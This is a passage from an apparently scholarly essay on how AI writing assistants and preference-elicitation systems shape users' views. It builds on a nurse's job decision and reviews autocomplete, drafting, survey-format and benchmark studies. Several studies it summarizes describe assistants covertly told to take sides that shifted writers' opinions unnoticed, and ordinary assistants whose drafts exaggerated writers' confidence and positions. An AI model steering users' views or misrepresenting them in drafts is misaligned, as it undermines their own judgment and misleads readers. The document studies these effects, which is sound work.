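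Other evidence concerns how AI models answer questions themselves. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten American and Chinese models thousands of everyday dilemmas, each with four options that reflected different values. Every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or higher in how often they chose each value, while correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

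Noise in people's answers explains some of this contrast. The models' profiles averaged thousands of choices, while each person made only about a hundred and gave the same answer to a repeated question just 69% of the time. That much noise would lower the correlations between people even if their values were similar. The average of the 47 people correlated with the models at 0.99. Huang and colleagues did not test whether models tend to pull users toward the models' own choices. If models do, every assistant might pull a nurse with unusual preferences toward what most people want.

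Models also share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting companies may overstate the number of independent opinions.

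Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, puts a number on this for forecasts. Three companies' models predicted the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions about world events, and their errors correlated at 0.77 on average. If $k$ equally good sources have errors that correlate at $r$, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

$$\frac{k}{1 + (k - 1)r}$$

independent sources. At 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2. Spiro cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, and at 0.2 three people would be worth about 2.1. But Spiro did not calculate the human correlation on the same questions. Some events surprise everyone, which makes any group's errors look alike. These were also older models, and forecasts have a right answer, whereas the nurse's choice may not.

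Researchers disagree about how alike different models are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that they give very similar answers to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request resemble each other even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas still passed the original paper's threshold for similarity. The original paper's own pairs passed it two to three times as often, so the shared request did not account for all of the similarity. In Schaeffer and colleagues' sample, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river, but nobody had checked how many people would do the same. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree too much depends on how much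 agreement one would otherwise expect.

The nurse doesn't need to settle this dispute. Agreement between assistants is weak evidence as long as they might share a bias, even if people often share one too. Disagreement is more informative, because if a second assistant leads her to the management post, at least one of the two conversations affected her answer. To find out whether assistants share a bias, researchers have to compare them with human helpers or with no helper at all.

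Human helpers aren't neutral either. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2024), student interviewers made 75% of the lapses that risked biasing an answer, and the AI interviewer made the rest. The nurse's colleagues on the ward may all think that good nurses stay with their patients. Talking to people who disagree with one another, and whose leanings she knows, would help her more than just choosing people over machines.

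### When only one helper could have drawn it out

These tests seem to penalize the best helpers. A good teacher, therapist or friend is valuable partly because they draw out insights that others would not. Suppose a woman realizes, after months with one therapist, that she has always chosen jobs to please her father. She may be right, even if none of her friends had ever suggested it. The formula above would count her insight toward the helper's share of the variation, and so rate it as less independent of the helper.

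One can reply that a person may need a helper to discover a value that the helper didn't create. Galileo needed a telescope to see the moons of Jupiter, but the telescope didn't put them there. Anyone who suspected a flaw in his lens could look through another telescope of similar power. Failing to see the moons with the naked eye would have proved nothing. Similarly, the therapist's client should compare her therapist with someone else who raises the same question about her father. Talking to a friend who never raises it wouldn't show what she would have concluded if someone else had.

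If a person states the value only when the question comes up, the two kinds of dependence can be written separately:

$$P(\text{states it}) = P(\text{question comes up}) \times P(\text{agrees} \mid \text{question comes up})$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the therapist raises the question with 80% of such clients and a friend would raise it with 10%. If 70% of those asked agree that it is true of them, whoever asks, then 56% of the therapist's clients will state the insight, compared with 7% of people who talk to the friend. The therapist's clients are eight times as likely to state it, but only because they are more likely to be asked. If 90% agreed when the therapist asked and only 30% when the friend did, the helper would also be affecting people's answers.

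The nurse's discovery passes this version of the test. Perhaps only the assistant thought to ask about the shifts she had swapped, but her sister, who thinks she should take the money, could go through the same rota with her and ask what she makes of it. If the nurse again concludes that she has been choosing patients over office work, she needed the assistant only to raise the question. The draft fails if she would have accepted "I want to improve care for the whole hospital" just as readily had her sister suggested it first, because then the content came from whoever spoke first.

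The distinction is less clear when several values compete. An assistant might draw out the nurse's real concern for patients but never ask about her equally real wish to pay off her debts. Her preference for the ward job would then depend on which value the assistant brought up. So a fair comparison needs a helper who also asks about whatever the assistant left out.

A helper can also mistake planting an idea for uncovering one. For example, a therapist might believe that all trouble at work goes back to a person's father, and client after client might come to agree, each saying that nobody else would have seen it. No single client could easily tell that anything was wrong, but someone who compared them would notice that they had all reached the same insight. Someone who is good at drawing people out should usually bring out the differences between them. Helper 1's nurses range from 2 to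 9 in the first table, but all score between 7 and 9 in the second. The spread of scores is only a rough check, because clients may really be alike, and a flatterer who tells each person what she hopes to hear will also produce a wide range.

### When several outcomes were open

Separating access from content works only if the content already exists. If the nurse had never weighed money against bedside work, she might have chosen the ward after talking with the assistant, but the management post after talking with an equally fair career adviser. She could have had good reasons either way, and might then have come to prefer whichever she chose. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which making a choice changed people's later preferences, most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain.

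It would be too strict to call her decision a distortion just because another helper would have led her to a different one. A bad night's sleep or a call from her sister might also have changed it, and we don't usually think such accidents make a decision any less a person's own. But an assistant, unlike a bad night's sleep, might push thousands of nurses in the same direction.

Suppose 1,000 undecided nurses would split evenly between ward and management jobs after talking to a varied group of fair helpers, but 900 choose the ward after talking to the assistant. At least 400 of those 900 would otherwise have chosen management, although nobody could say which ones. All 900 might have good reasons and still hold the same view a year later. Independence here would mean that nurses are about as likely to choose each job after talking to the assistant as after talking to the fair helpers, which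 can be checked only across many people. The comparison also depends on what counts as a fair group of helpers, since a group of ward nurses would not have produced an even split. Any rule that limits an AI's influence relative to a baseline faces the same difficulty in choosing that baseline.

The most useful check for one nurse is to tell her what the other conversation would have contained. The career adviser might have pointed out that a manager can fix the staffing problems she has complained about for years. If she considers this and still prefers the ward, for reasons that concern the jobs themselves, she has made her own judgment, even though she might have made a different one. If she no longer knows which job she wants, the assistant should help her keep thinking before it helps her reply to the hospital.

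## What offering a draft wording does to the user's view

Suppose the assistant skips that step and drafts the reply itself: "I am committed to bedside care and would be delighted to accept the ward position." The nurse changes "delighted" to "happy" and sends it. The letter may lead the hospital to think she has no doubts when she has several. Reading and signing it may also make her lose those doubts. Researchers have evidence of both harms, but most of it comes from separate studies that used different kinds of assistant.

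### Writing with an assistant that takes sides

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) began the work on changed views with *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without suggestions. Whenever the others paused, GPT-3 continued their sentence in gray text, which they could accept word by word. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to argue that social media is good or, for another group, that it is bad.

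People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to write sentences that took its side. In a survey afterward, 45% of those with the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group (d = 0.22). The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction (d = 0.19). Some people no doubt accepted text to finish quickly, but those who spent four to six minutes on their posts still leaned toward the assistant's side.

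Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, some of whom had worked on that study, followed it with two experiments on 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing. One group wrote alone, one received suggestions that favored the tests, and one read the AI's arguments as a list before writing. Autocomplete moved people's opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with writing alone, and it moved them more than the list did, so new information can't explain the whole effect. But the list came before the writing and the suggestions came during it, so the difference could be due to timing as well as to writing with an assistant.

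In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before having them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those with a biased assistant shifted from their earlier positions toward its side, while the control group did not shift. Most people who saw biased suggestions called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them.

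About 30% of the people with autocomplete in the first experiment accepted none of the suggested words. Dolan reports that their opinions shifted too. Williams-Ceci says that attitudes shifted "even including" these people, which could mean only that the average across everyone shifted. If Dolan is right, a person who accepts none of the suggestions can still come away with a different view.

### Reading instead of composing

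For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had 19 people write about social media with an opinionated assistant, then replayed each session and asked the writer what they had been thinking at each point. They also analyzed logs of 1,291 sessions from Jakesch and colleagues' experiment.

In the usual account of writing, people search their memory for something to say and then look for words. The interviewees started this way, but a suggestion appeared within a second or two of a pause, often while they were still thinking. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," one of them said. They decided instead whether they agreed with the sentence on the screen, which took less effort than working out what they thought.

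Participants didn't need to agree strongly with a suggestion to accept it. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted text about fake news, mental health and harassment because the suggestions "weren't wrong." The nurse could likewise reject every false sentence and still send a one-sided letter, because she can judge only the sentences she sees. "I am committed to bedside care" isn't wrong, but if she had started from a blank page, she might have written first about her debts. Bhat and colleagues compare this to the way news organizations influence which issues the public thinks about, even when they don't change people's opinions on those issues.

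The logs fit these accounts. Participants took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner, probably because they spent much of the time they saved judging suggestions. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that the topic would appear in someone's post by 3.97, and the odds that they would write about it in their own words by 1.65. If 20 out of 100 people would raise a topic without a suggestion, multiplying the odds by 3.97 would raise that number to about 50, and multiplying them by 1.65 would raise it to about 29.

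These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence. Its suggestions continued whatever people were writing, so someone already writing about addiction would have seen more suggestions about it. The comparison between groups is firmer evidence, because people were assigned to groups at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more than the control group about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and people with the favorable one wrote more about friends, family and global connections.

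People who rejected a suggestion sometimes still wrote about its topic. Two interviewees who disagreed with the assistant wrote counterarguments, and so took up points they might never have raised. Yet most of the writers felt in control because they could delete anything they didn't want. One said the assistant hadn't influenced them because they had turned down some of its suggestions. But even though the writers controlled each sentence, they didn't control which ideas the assistant offered them.

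### Coming to believe one's own words

An assistant can influence what people write about without changing their opinions. But psychologists had evidence long before AI assistants that people come to believe what they have said. Kopietz, Hellmann and colleagues (2010), in *Shared-Reality Effects on Memory*, describe the classic experiment, which E. Tory Higgins and William Rholes published in 1978:

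1. Participants learned that they would describe a man named Donald to someone who knew him, and that this listener either liked or disliked him.
2. They read a short essay about Donald. It was ambiguous, so that a reader could call the same behavior "persistent" or "stubborn."
3. They wrote their description, which usually suited the listener's attitude.
4. Later, they tried to recall the original essay.

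People remembered the essay as more favorable if they had written a favorable description, and less favorable if they had written an unfavorable one. Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005), in *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory*, add that the bias appeared even in people who first tried to recall the essay two weeks later. It did not appear in people who expected to write a description but never did. Writing the description therefore seems to have been necessary, since knowing what the listener thought did not produce the bias by itself.

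Slanting a description to suit the listener wasn't always enough to produce the bias, though. In Echterhoff and colleagues' experiments, the bias disappeared when participants learned that the listener had failed to recognize the man from their description. It also disappeared when the listener belonged to a group they didn't identify with, apparently because they trusted that person's judgment less. Kopietz and colleagues found the bias when people slanted the description on their own, but not when they were explicitly told to. People also adapted their descriptions more when the experimenters had made them doubt their ability to judge others. Echterhoff and colleagues conclude that people adopt the slanted version when they are unsure and the listener helps them settle on a view.

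An undecided nurse talking to an assistant she trusts meets most of these conditions. In the social media study, 84% of participants called the assistant knowledgeable when it shared their view, and when it didn't, only 15% said it wasn't knowledgeable. If the assistant tells the nurse "That's very clear," she also gets the signal of success that Echterhoff and colleagues' participants needed. But she is deciding what she wants, not remembering facts about a stranger, and the assistant wrote her sentence, whereas those participants wrote their own descriptions.

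The interviews suggest how people come to treat supplied words as their own. One writer accepted a general sentence about social media connecting people, then added examples from their own life because they wanted to explain "why" they had said it. Bhat and colleagues think that adding personal reasons may be what makes the suggestions persuasive. This explanation is supported by older research on self-persuasion, in which people tend to be swayed more by arguments they have worked out themselves. It also fits the choice-blindness experiments, in which people moved further toward an altered answer if they had explained it.

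Williams-Ceci mentions three possible explanations for the shift in attitudes. The first is that people dislike the mismatch between what they wrote and what they think, so they change their opinion to remove it. The second is Bem's theory that people with unclear feelings infer them from their own behavior. The nurse, for example, might read her sent email and conclude that she must be committed. The third is that writing about one side makes its arguments easier to remember when people answer the survey.

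The experiments weren't designed to decide between these explanations. If people who accepted no suggestions did shift, that somewhat favors the third, because it doesn't require them to have endorsed anything. The shift it describes would also be the easiest to undo, since the nurse could recover the missing arguments by hearing them again. Jakesch and colleagues also found that the assistant affected people's posts from the first sentence on. If arguments had won people over, one would expect their posts to move toward the assistant's side gradually.

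### What ordinary assistants do to a text

All the assistants so far had instructions to take a side. GPT-3 tended to follow writers who argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers inserted a hidden reminder just before the writer's latest sentence each time the model made a suggestion. An ordinary assistant has no such reminder and will probably go along with whatever the nurse seems to favor, but its draft may still overstate how much she favors it.

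Röttger and colleagues tested this with ordinary versions of ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. In their main study, 1,501 people in Britain each considered three political proposals. For each one, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. A model then wrote a paragraph based on one of these three. Participants could edit the model's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, then chose which paragraph they would rather use to explain their view to someone.

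Participants edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, usually lightly. They preferred it to their own in 63% of cases, and in just over half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. They had already written their own paragraph, so they didn't choose the AI's to save effort.

About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them. The ratings below are on a scale from 0 to 100 and exclude the AI paragraphs that writers had liked less than their own.

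| How the writer or text seemed | Change with AI (points) |
|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Extreme in political opinion | +4.5 |
| Open to changing their mind | −0.8 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

Röttger and colleagues had writers answer some of the same questions about themselves that readers answered about them. Readers' impressions matched the writers' answers less well when AI had helped. This is evidence against the idea that the writers really were as confident as the AI-assisted paragraphs made them sound and had only failed to get it across, as their own explanations suggest. Many writers therefore approved a paragraph as a better statement of their opinion although it gave other people a worse idea of it.

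The effect was largest for people who sounded unsure. Writers whose own paragraphs ranked near the bottom for confidence gained 18.3 points with AI, while those near the top gained 2.6. A nurse who writes, "I think I'd probably rather stay on the ward," is therefore likely to get back something much firmer. Her hesitation is part of the message, since the hospital can infer from it that she might still accept the management post on different terms.

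Giving the model more input reduced the change but didn't eliminate it. Averaged over the 20 qualities that readers rated on this scale, the change was 10.5 points when the model had only the writer's rating, 10.2 when it had the bullet points, 6.0 when it had the full paragraph and was told to improve it, and 4.8 when it was told to rewrite the paragraph instead.

In a later study, Röttger and colleagues tried to stop the models from making writers seem more extreme. A 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's position reduced the effect only from 7.4 points to 6.2, which could have been chance. They then had the models write several drafts at a time and used two reward models to choose among them. One predicted how readers would place each draft from 0 to 100, and the other predicted from the bullet points how readers would place the writer's own paragraph. If $s_{\text{draft}}$ and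 $s_{\text{writer}}$ are the two predictions, the draft is more extreme than the writer by

$$\delta = |s_{\text{draft}} - 50| - |s_{\text{writer}} - 50|$$

The system chose the draft with the smallest penalty. The penalty was $0.688\,\delta$ for drafts that were too extreme and $0.448\,|\delta|$ for drafts that were too moderate, because more writers objected to seeming extreme. Suppose a writer's own paragraph would score 70, and three drafts score 82, 74 and 65. Their penalties are 8.3, 2.8 and 2.2, so the system picks the draft at 65, even though 74 is closer to 70. The formula also doesn't account for which side a draft takes, so a draft at 30 would get no penalty, although a model that works from the writer's own reasons should rarely produce one.

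This method cut the effect to 3.4 points, but it also cut the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI's paragraph from 58.9% to 48.8%. The chosen drafts also made writers seem less confident, clear and knowledgeable than the usual AI drafts did. Readers tend to see these qualities together, so it is hard to remove one and keep the rest. Developers who train assistants on which drafts users like will therefore tend to train them to exaggerate.

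### A false text or a changed writer

Röttger and colleagues show that ordinary assistants misrepresent people, but they did not ask writers for their opinions again after the writers had approved the AI's paragraphs, so their study does not show that the assistants changed anyone's mind. In the autocomplete experiments, people did change their minds, but those assistants had instructions to take a side.

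| Study | Assistant | Did the text misrepresent the writer? | Did the writer's view change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | Told to take a side | Probably | Yes |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues, as described by Dolan | Told to take a side | Not reported | Yes |
| Bhat and colleagues | Told to take a side | It raised topics the writer hadn't planned | A few writers said so |
| Röttger and colleagues | Ordinary | Yes | Not measured |

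The "probably" in the first row is based on a comparison of two effects. The posts moved toward the assistant's side by about 0.5 standard deviations, while the writers' survey answers moved by about 0.2. This suggests that people's posts moved further than their opinions did, though the comparison is rough because the two measures differ.

Mor Naaman, who worked on all three autocomplete studies, defends the use of biased assistants in the experiments. In a statement quoted in Scientific American, he calls bias that someone has explicitly built into an AI "a very plausible scenario." The experiments are good evidence about a company or government that wants to sway people. They are weaker evidence about the nurse's assistant, which has no stake in which job she takes. None of these four studies tested whether an ordinary draft makes an undecided person somewhat more certain. That is a reasonable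 guess, since such drafts sound more certain than their writers and people tend to believe what they have said.

The nurse can write to the hospital again if the email misrepresents her, provided the management post is still open. But if the draft has changed her view, the email will match what she now thinks, and she will have nothing to correct. A developer who checks drafts only by asking users whether they are accurate would count that change as a success.

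Misrepresentation also affects readers. In two further studies, Röttger and colleagues found that readers trusted AI-assisted writers with slightly more money in a game, and that AI-assisted paragraphs persuaded them more than the writers' own. Both effects were largest for the paragraphs that differed most from the writer's own. Paragraphs that the AI had changed little were no more persuasive than the originals.

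### Why warnings do so little

Telling people what the assistant does, the simplest remedy, made no reliable difference in two studies. In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it straight afterward, but neither reduced the shift in their opinions. In a study of another 669 writers, Röttger and colleagues made about 500 click through notices, some of them stating that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme, and showed the rest no notice. The notices had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the AI's paragraph or preferred it, even though most writers in the main study had said they didn't want to seem more extreme.

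Warnings about AI do work in some settings. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports three experiments in which people classified items with the help of an AI that made systematic errors. In the third, a general warning didn't stop people from following the AI's bad advice, but it made them less likely to repeat its errors when they later worked alone. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT, which openly tried to change their minds about economic policy. It persuaded people less when they had read beforehand that its training favored the other party.

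In both of those settings, people could see what they needed to discount, either a recommendation or an argument from someone else. A person writing with autocomplete sees a sentence that she agrees with and has partly written herself. Röttger and colleagues infer from their result that writers don't exaggerate out of ignorance, and probably accept some distortion in return for clearer prose. That may be true of many writers, but someone can know that AI drafts tend to exaggerate and still not notice that "committed to" exaggerates in her case. Williams-Ceci's team suspects that a warning has to appear next to the biased suggestion to have any effect, but they haven't tested this yet.

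### The case for drafts

Assistants should still sometimes offer a wording, because some people can't say what they want without one. Carmita Wood needed a word that other people supplied. Without a draft, even a flawed one, people often write nothing, or write something vague that misrepresents them just as badly. One of Bhat and colleagues' interviewees said they would never have thought of misinformation or hate speech on their own, and was glad of the suggestion. If that person did care about these issues, the assistant helped them say so.

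The benefit is clearest for people writing in a second language. In *Integrating DeepL Write and Claude AI to enhance argumentative writing competence*, engineering students in India said that AI tools made writing easier, gave them confidence and helped them organize their arguments. *Is Gen AI an editor or a revision tool?* reports that some learners of English adopted the AI's revisions selectively and came to see revising as a way to develop their meaning, though this was after a single task. Readers in Röttger and colleagues' study were much more likely to take AI-assisted writers for native speakers. That impression is wrong when the writer isn't one, but a nurse from Manila may reasonably want the hospital to judge her reasons rather than her grammar.

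AI drafts also have drawbacks for these writers. One student in *Is it drinking poison to quench thirst?* complained of developing "a rigid writing approach" from using AI, and another grew increasingly uneasy about being unable to stop. The people who most need a draft are also likely to be the ones it changes most, since AI altered weak paragraphs more than strong ones. Someone still learning English may not hear the difference between "I am committed to" and "I am leaning toward," so she is less likely to notice when a draft exaggerates her view.

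A draft's effect on someone's view also depends on what she has already decided. If the nurse knows that she wants the ward job, and why, a draft mostly saves her the trouble of phrasing it. Bhat and colleagues therefore suggest that designers offer inline suggestions only when the writer's direction is already clear. If the nurse is undecided, the draft may settle the question for her, and she may not notice that she hadn't yet made up her mind.

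Writing her own version first would not be enough to protect her, since all the writers in Röttger and colleagues' study did that and most still chose the AI's paragraph. But it would give her own words to compare with the draft. The assistant could put "I think I'd probably rather stay on the ward" next to "I am committed to bedside care" and ask whether she meant to drop the "probably."

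## Open questions and what they leave out

Even if the assistant shows the nurse her own words next to its draft, she has still read the draft. It could instead write nothing and ask, "What do you want from your work?" An open question gives her no sentence to approve just because it sounds good. Questions can still influence people, since chatbots instructed never to take sides briefly shifted users' values. But a more obvious problem is that people answering an open question leave out things that matter to them.

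### The same question with and without a list

Survey researchers have tested almost exactly this question. In an experiment published in 1979, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked two comparable groups of people what they would most prefer in a job. One group answered in their own words, and the other chose from a card with five options. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, give the results:

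| Most preferred in a job | Chosen from the card | In people's own words |
|---|---|---|
| Important work, a feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3% |
| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| High income | 12.4% | Almost the same |
| No danger of being fired | 7.2% | Almost the same |
| Short hours, lots of free time | 3.0% | Somewhat lower |
| Something else | About 1% | Nearly 60% |

The answers missing from the card included liking the job (17.0%), pleasant work (15.4%) and good working conditions (14.9%). Hardly anyone who had the card mentioned them.

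To check whether the card was just a bad one, Schuman and Presser wrote new options based on the open answers and ran the experiment twice more. The new options still covered only 58% of what people said unprompted, and the two groups still differed on the options they shared. The format also affected apparent differences between men and women. In the first experiment, men were more likely than women to choose pay and advancement from the card, but the open answers showed no such difference.

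Open questions aren't clearly better than questions with a list of answers. When Schuman and Presser asked what would best prepare children for life, 61.5% of people chose "to think for themselves" from a list, but only 4.6% gave a similar answer when there was no list. Kalton and Schuman report indirect evidence that a well-made list sometimes classifies people more accurately. Schuman and Presser, quoted in Effortmark's *Book review*, concede that they found no strong support for the view that open questions are superior, but they think that abandoning them altogether "would be a serious mistake."

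### Why each format misses things

Schwarz and Hippler (1990), in *Response Alternatives*, attribute the gap to memory and the habits of conversation. People answering an open question must recall everything unaided, while a list only requires them to recognize what applies. They also tend not to say what seems obvious, so the nurse may not mention that she wants to keep living near her sister. And they may be unsure what the questioner is looking for, so she might think regular hours are too trivial to count.

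A list of options helps with all of this, but people seldom report anything it omits, even if it includes "other." They also treat the options as a hint about what is normal. In one study, 16% of people said they watched at least two and a half hours of television a day when that was the highest option, compared with 38% when it was near the bottom of the scale. If an assistant offers the nurse three degrees of commitment to patient care, she may assume that the middle one is typical.

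Open answers show what comes to mind most easily, which may not be what matters most. KFF's *What Issues Are Most Important To Voters in This Election?* reports that foreign policy came third when American voters named their most important issue, but seventh of nine when they rated a list. The economy came first both times. In *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?*, the political scientist John Geer (1988) defended open questions against the charge that they mainly test how articulate people are. He found that almost everyone answered them, and that the few who didn't seemed uninterested in the topic. His later experiment, *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* (Geer 1991), found that the answers on balance reflected people's important concerns. That supports trusting what the nurse mentions, but it doesn't show that what she leaves out is unimportant to her.

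An open question can also steer people by its scope. In *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, Yeager, Larson and colleagues varied a standard survey question about the most important problem facing the country. According to ScienceBlog, 1% of people named global warming or the environment when asked the standard question, 7% when asked about the world today, and 14% when asked about the world in the future. Stanford reports 25% for a version about the most serious future problem "if nothing is done to stop it." These answers don't contradict each other, because the questions are different. An assistant also has to choose between different questions, such as "What do you want from your work?" and "What would you hate to give up?"

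Some surveys combine the formats. In *Wiki surveys*, Salganik describes one in which people repeatedly chose between two ideas for making New York City greener and could add their own for others to judge. The mayor's office supplied the first 25 ideas, and participants added 464. Eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas came from participants.

### Letting a model choose the questions

A survey puts the same questions to everyone, but an assistant can choose each question in light of the last answer. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested this with 388 people in three domains: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what counts as a valid email address. They call the method generative active task elicitation. For five minutes, GPT-4 questioned each person in one of three ways:

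- **Open questions**, such as what hobbies someone enjoys and why.
- **Yes-or-no questions**, such as "Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?"
- **Edge cases** to judge, such as whether a starving person may steal bread that would otherwise go to waste.

Other participants wrote a description of their preferences without help. Everyone then judged a set of new cases (16 articles, 28 thefts or 54 addresses), and GPT-4 used what each person had said to estimate the probability $p$ that they would answer yes to each one. Its score was the probability it had given to the person's actual answer:

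$$p(\text{correct}) = \begin{cases} p & \text{if the person said yes} \\ 1 - p & \text{if the person said no} \end{cases}$$

Li and colleagues plotted how much this score had improved after each minute and compared the areas under the curves, which rewards methods that learn quickly. Suppose one method adds 0.10 in the first minute and nothing afterward, while another adds 0.02 every minute. After five minutes, both have improved the score by 0.10, but the areas are 0.45 and 0.25.

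By this measure, open questions did better than people's own descriptions for articles and emails, and about as well for stealing bread. After the full five minutes, GPT-4's questions still generally scored higher, though not always by a statistically significant margin. Li and colleagues conclude that their methods learn quickly and then level off. When a different model, GPT-4o, made the predictions from the same conversations, open questions still did better for articles but did worse for emails.

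People who wrote their own descriptions overestimated how complete the descriptions were. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how well they had covered their taste in articles at 5.3 before they saw the test cases and 3.9 afterward. One person wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu. A concrete case can reveal an exception that the person would not have thought to mention.

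Li and colleagues also checked whether talking to GPT-4 had changed people's preferences. They compared the share of people who said yes to each test case after a conversation with the share among those who had written alone, and found no shift. This comparison is a useful test of helper-independence because it includes a group with no helper. But shifts in opposite directions would have canceled out, and only about 30 people in each domain wrote alone, too few to rule out a modest shift in one direction.

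The choice of follow-up questions can also narrow a conversation. Li and colleagues tried another model, Mixtral. Once it learned that one person loved post-apocalyptic fiction, it kept returning to the subject. More than ten turns later, the person asked to talk about running instead, and the model asked whether running might build resilience in a post-apocalyptic scenario. If the nurse mentions patients first, an assistant that does this could spend twenty minutes asking about them and never learn about her debts.

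### Suggesting what to consider

The system that Blair and colleagues built for defining "respectful" behavior also suggests features that the participant hasn't mentioned. To vary the examples, it first sorts sample behaviors into groups and shows a typical one from each. After the participant has responded to the suggestions and revised any earlier answers, it asks about the behavior whose classification is most uncertain. Uncertainty is $1 - |p_1 - p_0|$, where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities the system assigns to "respectful" and "disrespectful."

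In one study, 21 people judged respect. The system predicted their verdicts with 68% accuracy, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective dialogue. In a second study, nine people judged what a self-driving car should do in a moral dilemma, and the accuracies were 65% and 53%. With so few people, the true gain in the second study could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27 percentage points.

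Some of the gain may have come from people changing their minds. Interviews with the 21 showed that five had reconsidered their definition of respect after seeing the system's proposed alternatives. Blair and colleagues regard this as refinement. They may be right, but nobody asked these people again later or showed them a different set of alternatives.

Reactions alone sometimes predicted people's verdicts better than the conversation did. A small neural network that learned from 30 of each person's verdicts, with no explanations, was right 79% of the time in the car study but only 59% of the time in the respect study. The network received each car dilemma as a ready-made list of features, such as who would be harmed, so it depended less on explanations to identify what was relevant. The conversation also used far fewer examples, six for the car and four for respect.

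### When the person can't answer yet

Asking people what they want works only if they can answer. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that people often know too little about a subject to have a preference, so a helper must teach them something before it asks. A new hiker who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread on a boot, can't say how much she wants. Similarly, the nurse may have no idea how much responsibility for budgets she would like as a manager, and if the assistant pressed her for an answer, she would probably make one up.

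Their model of a user starts with an item that would suit her, such as a particular pair of boots. At first she is aware of only a few of the features that matter to her, and the helper can bring out the rest in three ways:

- A question is enough for **search features**, such as price.
- She needs to see examples to form a preference about **experience features**, such as whether a film builds tension slowly.
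- She needs an explanation for **credence features**, such as the choice between two unfamiliar fabrics.

Saracay and colleagues tried this on 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. Everyone needed examples or an explanation for at least one of ten features. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. Different people had trouble with different features, so a helper can't work from a fixed list of hard questions.

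They then built a benchmark with simulated shoppers for clothes, films and books. An AI model talks with a shopper for up to five turns, searches a catalog and recommends five items. The shopper chooses one using only the preferences she has formed by then, and the pair succeed if she picks the item that suits her. None of the five models tested scored above 56% in any domain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it had all of a shopper's preferences from the start, but 27.6% when it had to draw them out in conversation.

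GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% when questions could bring out every preference, but 27.7% when some preferences required examples or explanations. With every model, the typical conversation contained no explanations. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions only asked shoppers to confirm what they had already said. When Saracay and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 mini's item descriptions with complete ones, its success rate rose from 36% to 46%. Stronger models released since then may offer more explanations.

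However, the benchmark can't measure the risk that an explanation will sway someone, because each simulated shopper has a fixed target. An explanation can reveal what that target implies but can't change it. In the sweater study, stating any preference counted as success, whether the explanation had informed the person or swayed them. If the assistant tells the nurse that managers spend much of their week in meetings, it teaches her something true and also pushes her toward the ward. So these results show that questions are often not enough, but they don't show that explanations are safe.

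### What happens to preferences nobody asks about

Questions and explanations take time, and an assistant that skips them has to guess. Park, Donahue and Raghavan, in *When to Ask a Question*, describe this trade-off with a simple model. A user has $n$ yes-or-no preferences. The assistant asks about $k$ of them, guesses the rest and gets $B$ wrong, which leaves the user with a benefit of

$$U = n - k - B$$

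Suppose, with invented numbers, that nurses have ten preferences about a job. About 85% of nurses tend to say yes to all ten, the rest tend to say no, and any nurse departs from her group's pattern 10% of the time. If the assistant asks nothing and assumes the majority pattern, the benefit averages 9 for the majority and 1 for the minority, or 7.8 overall. If it asks one question and guesses the rest from the answer, the benefit averages about 7.4 for both groups. An assistant that maximizes average benefit would therefore choose asking nothing over asking that one question, and nurses with unusual preferences would get a job description based on the majority's preferences. Park and colleagues show more generally that asking can reduce this inequality.

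### How counselors and doctors handle it

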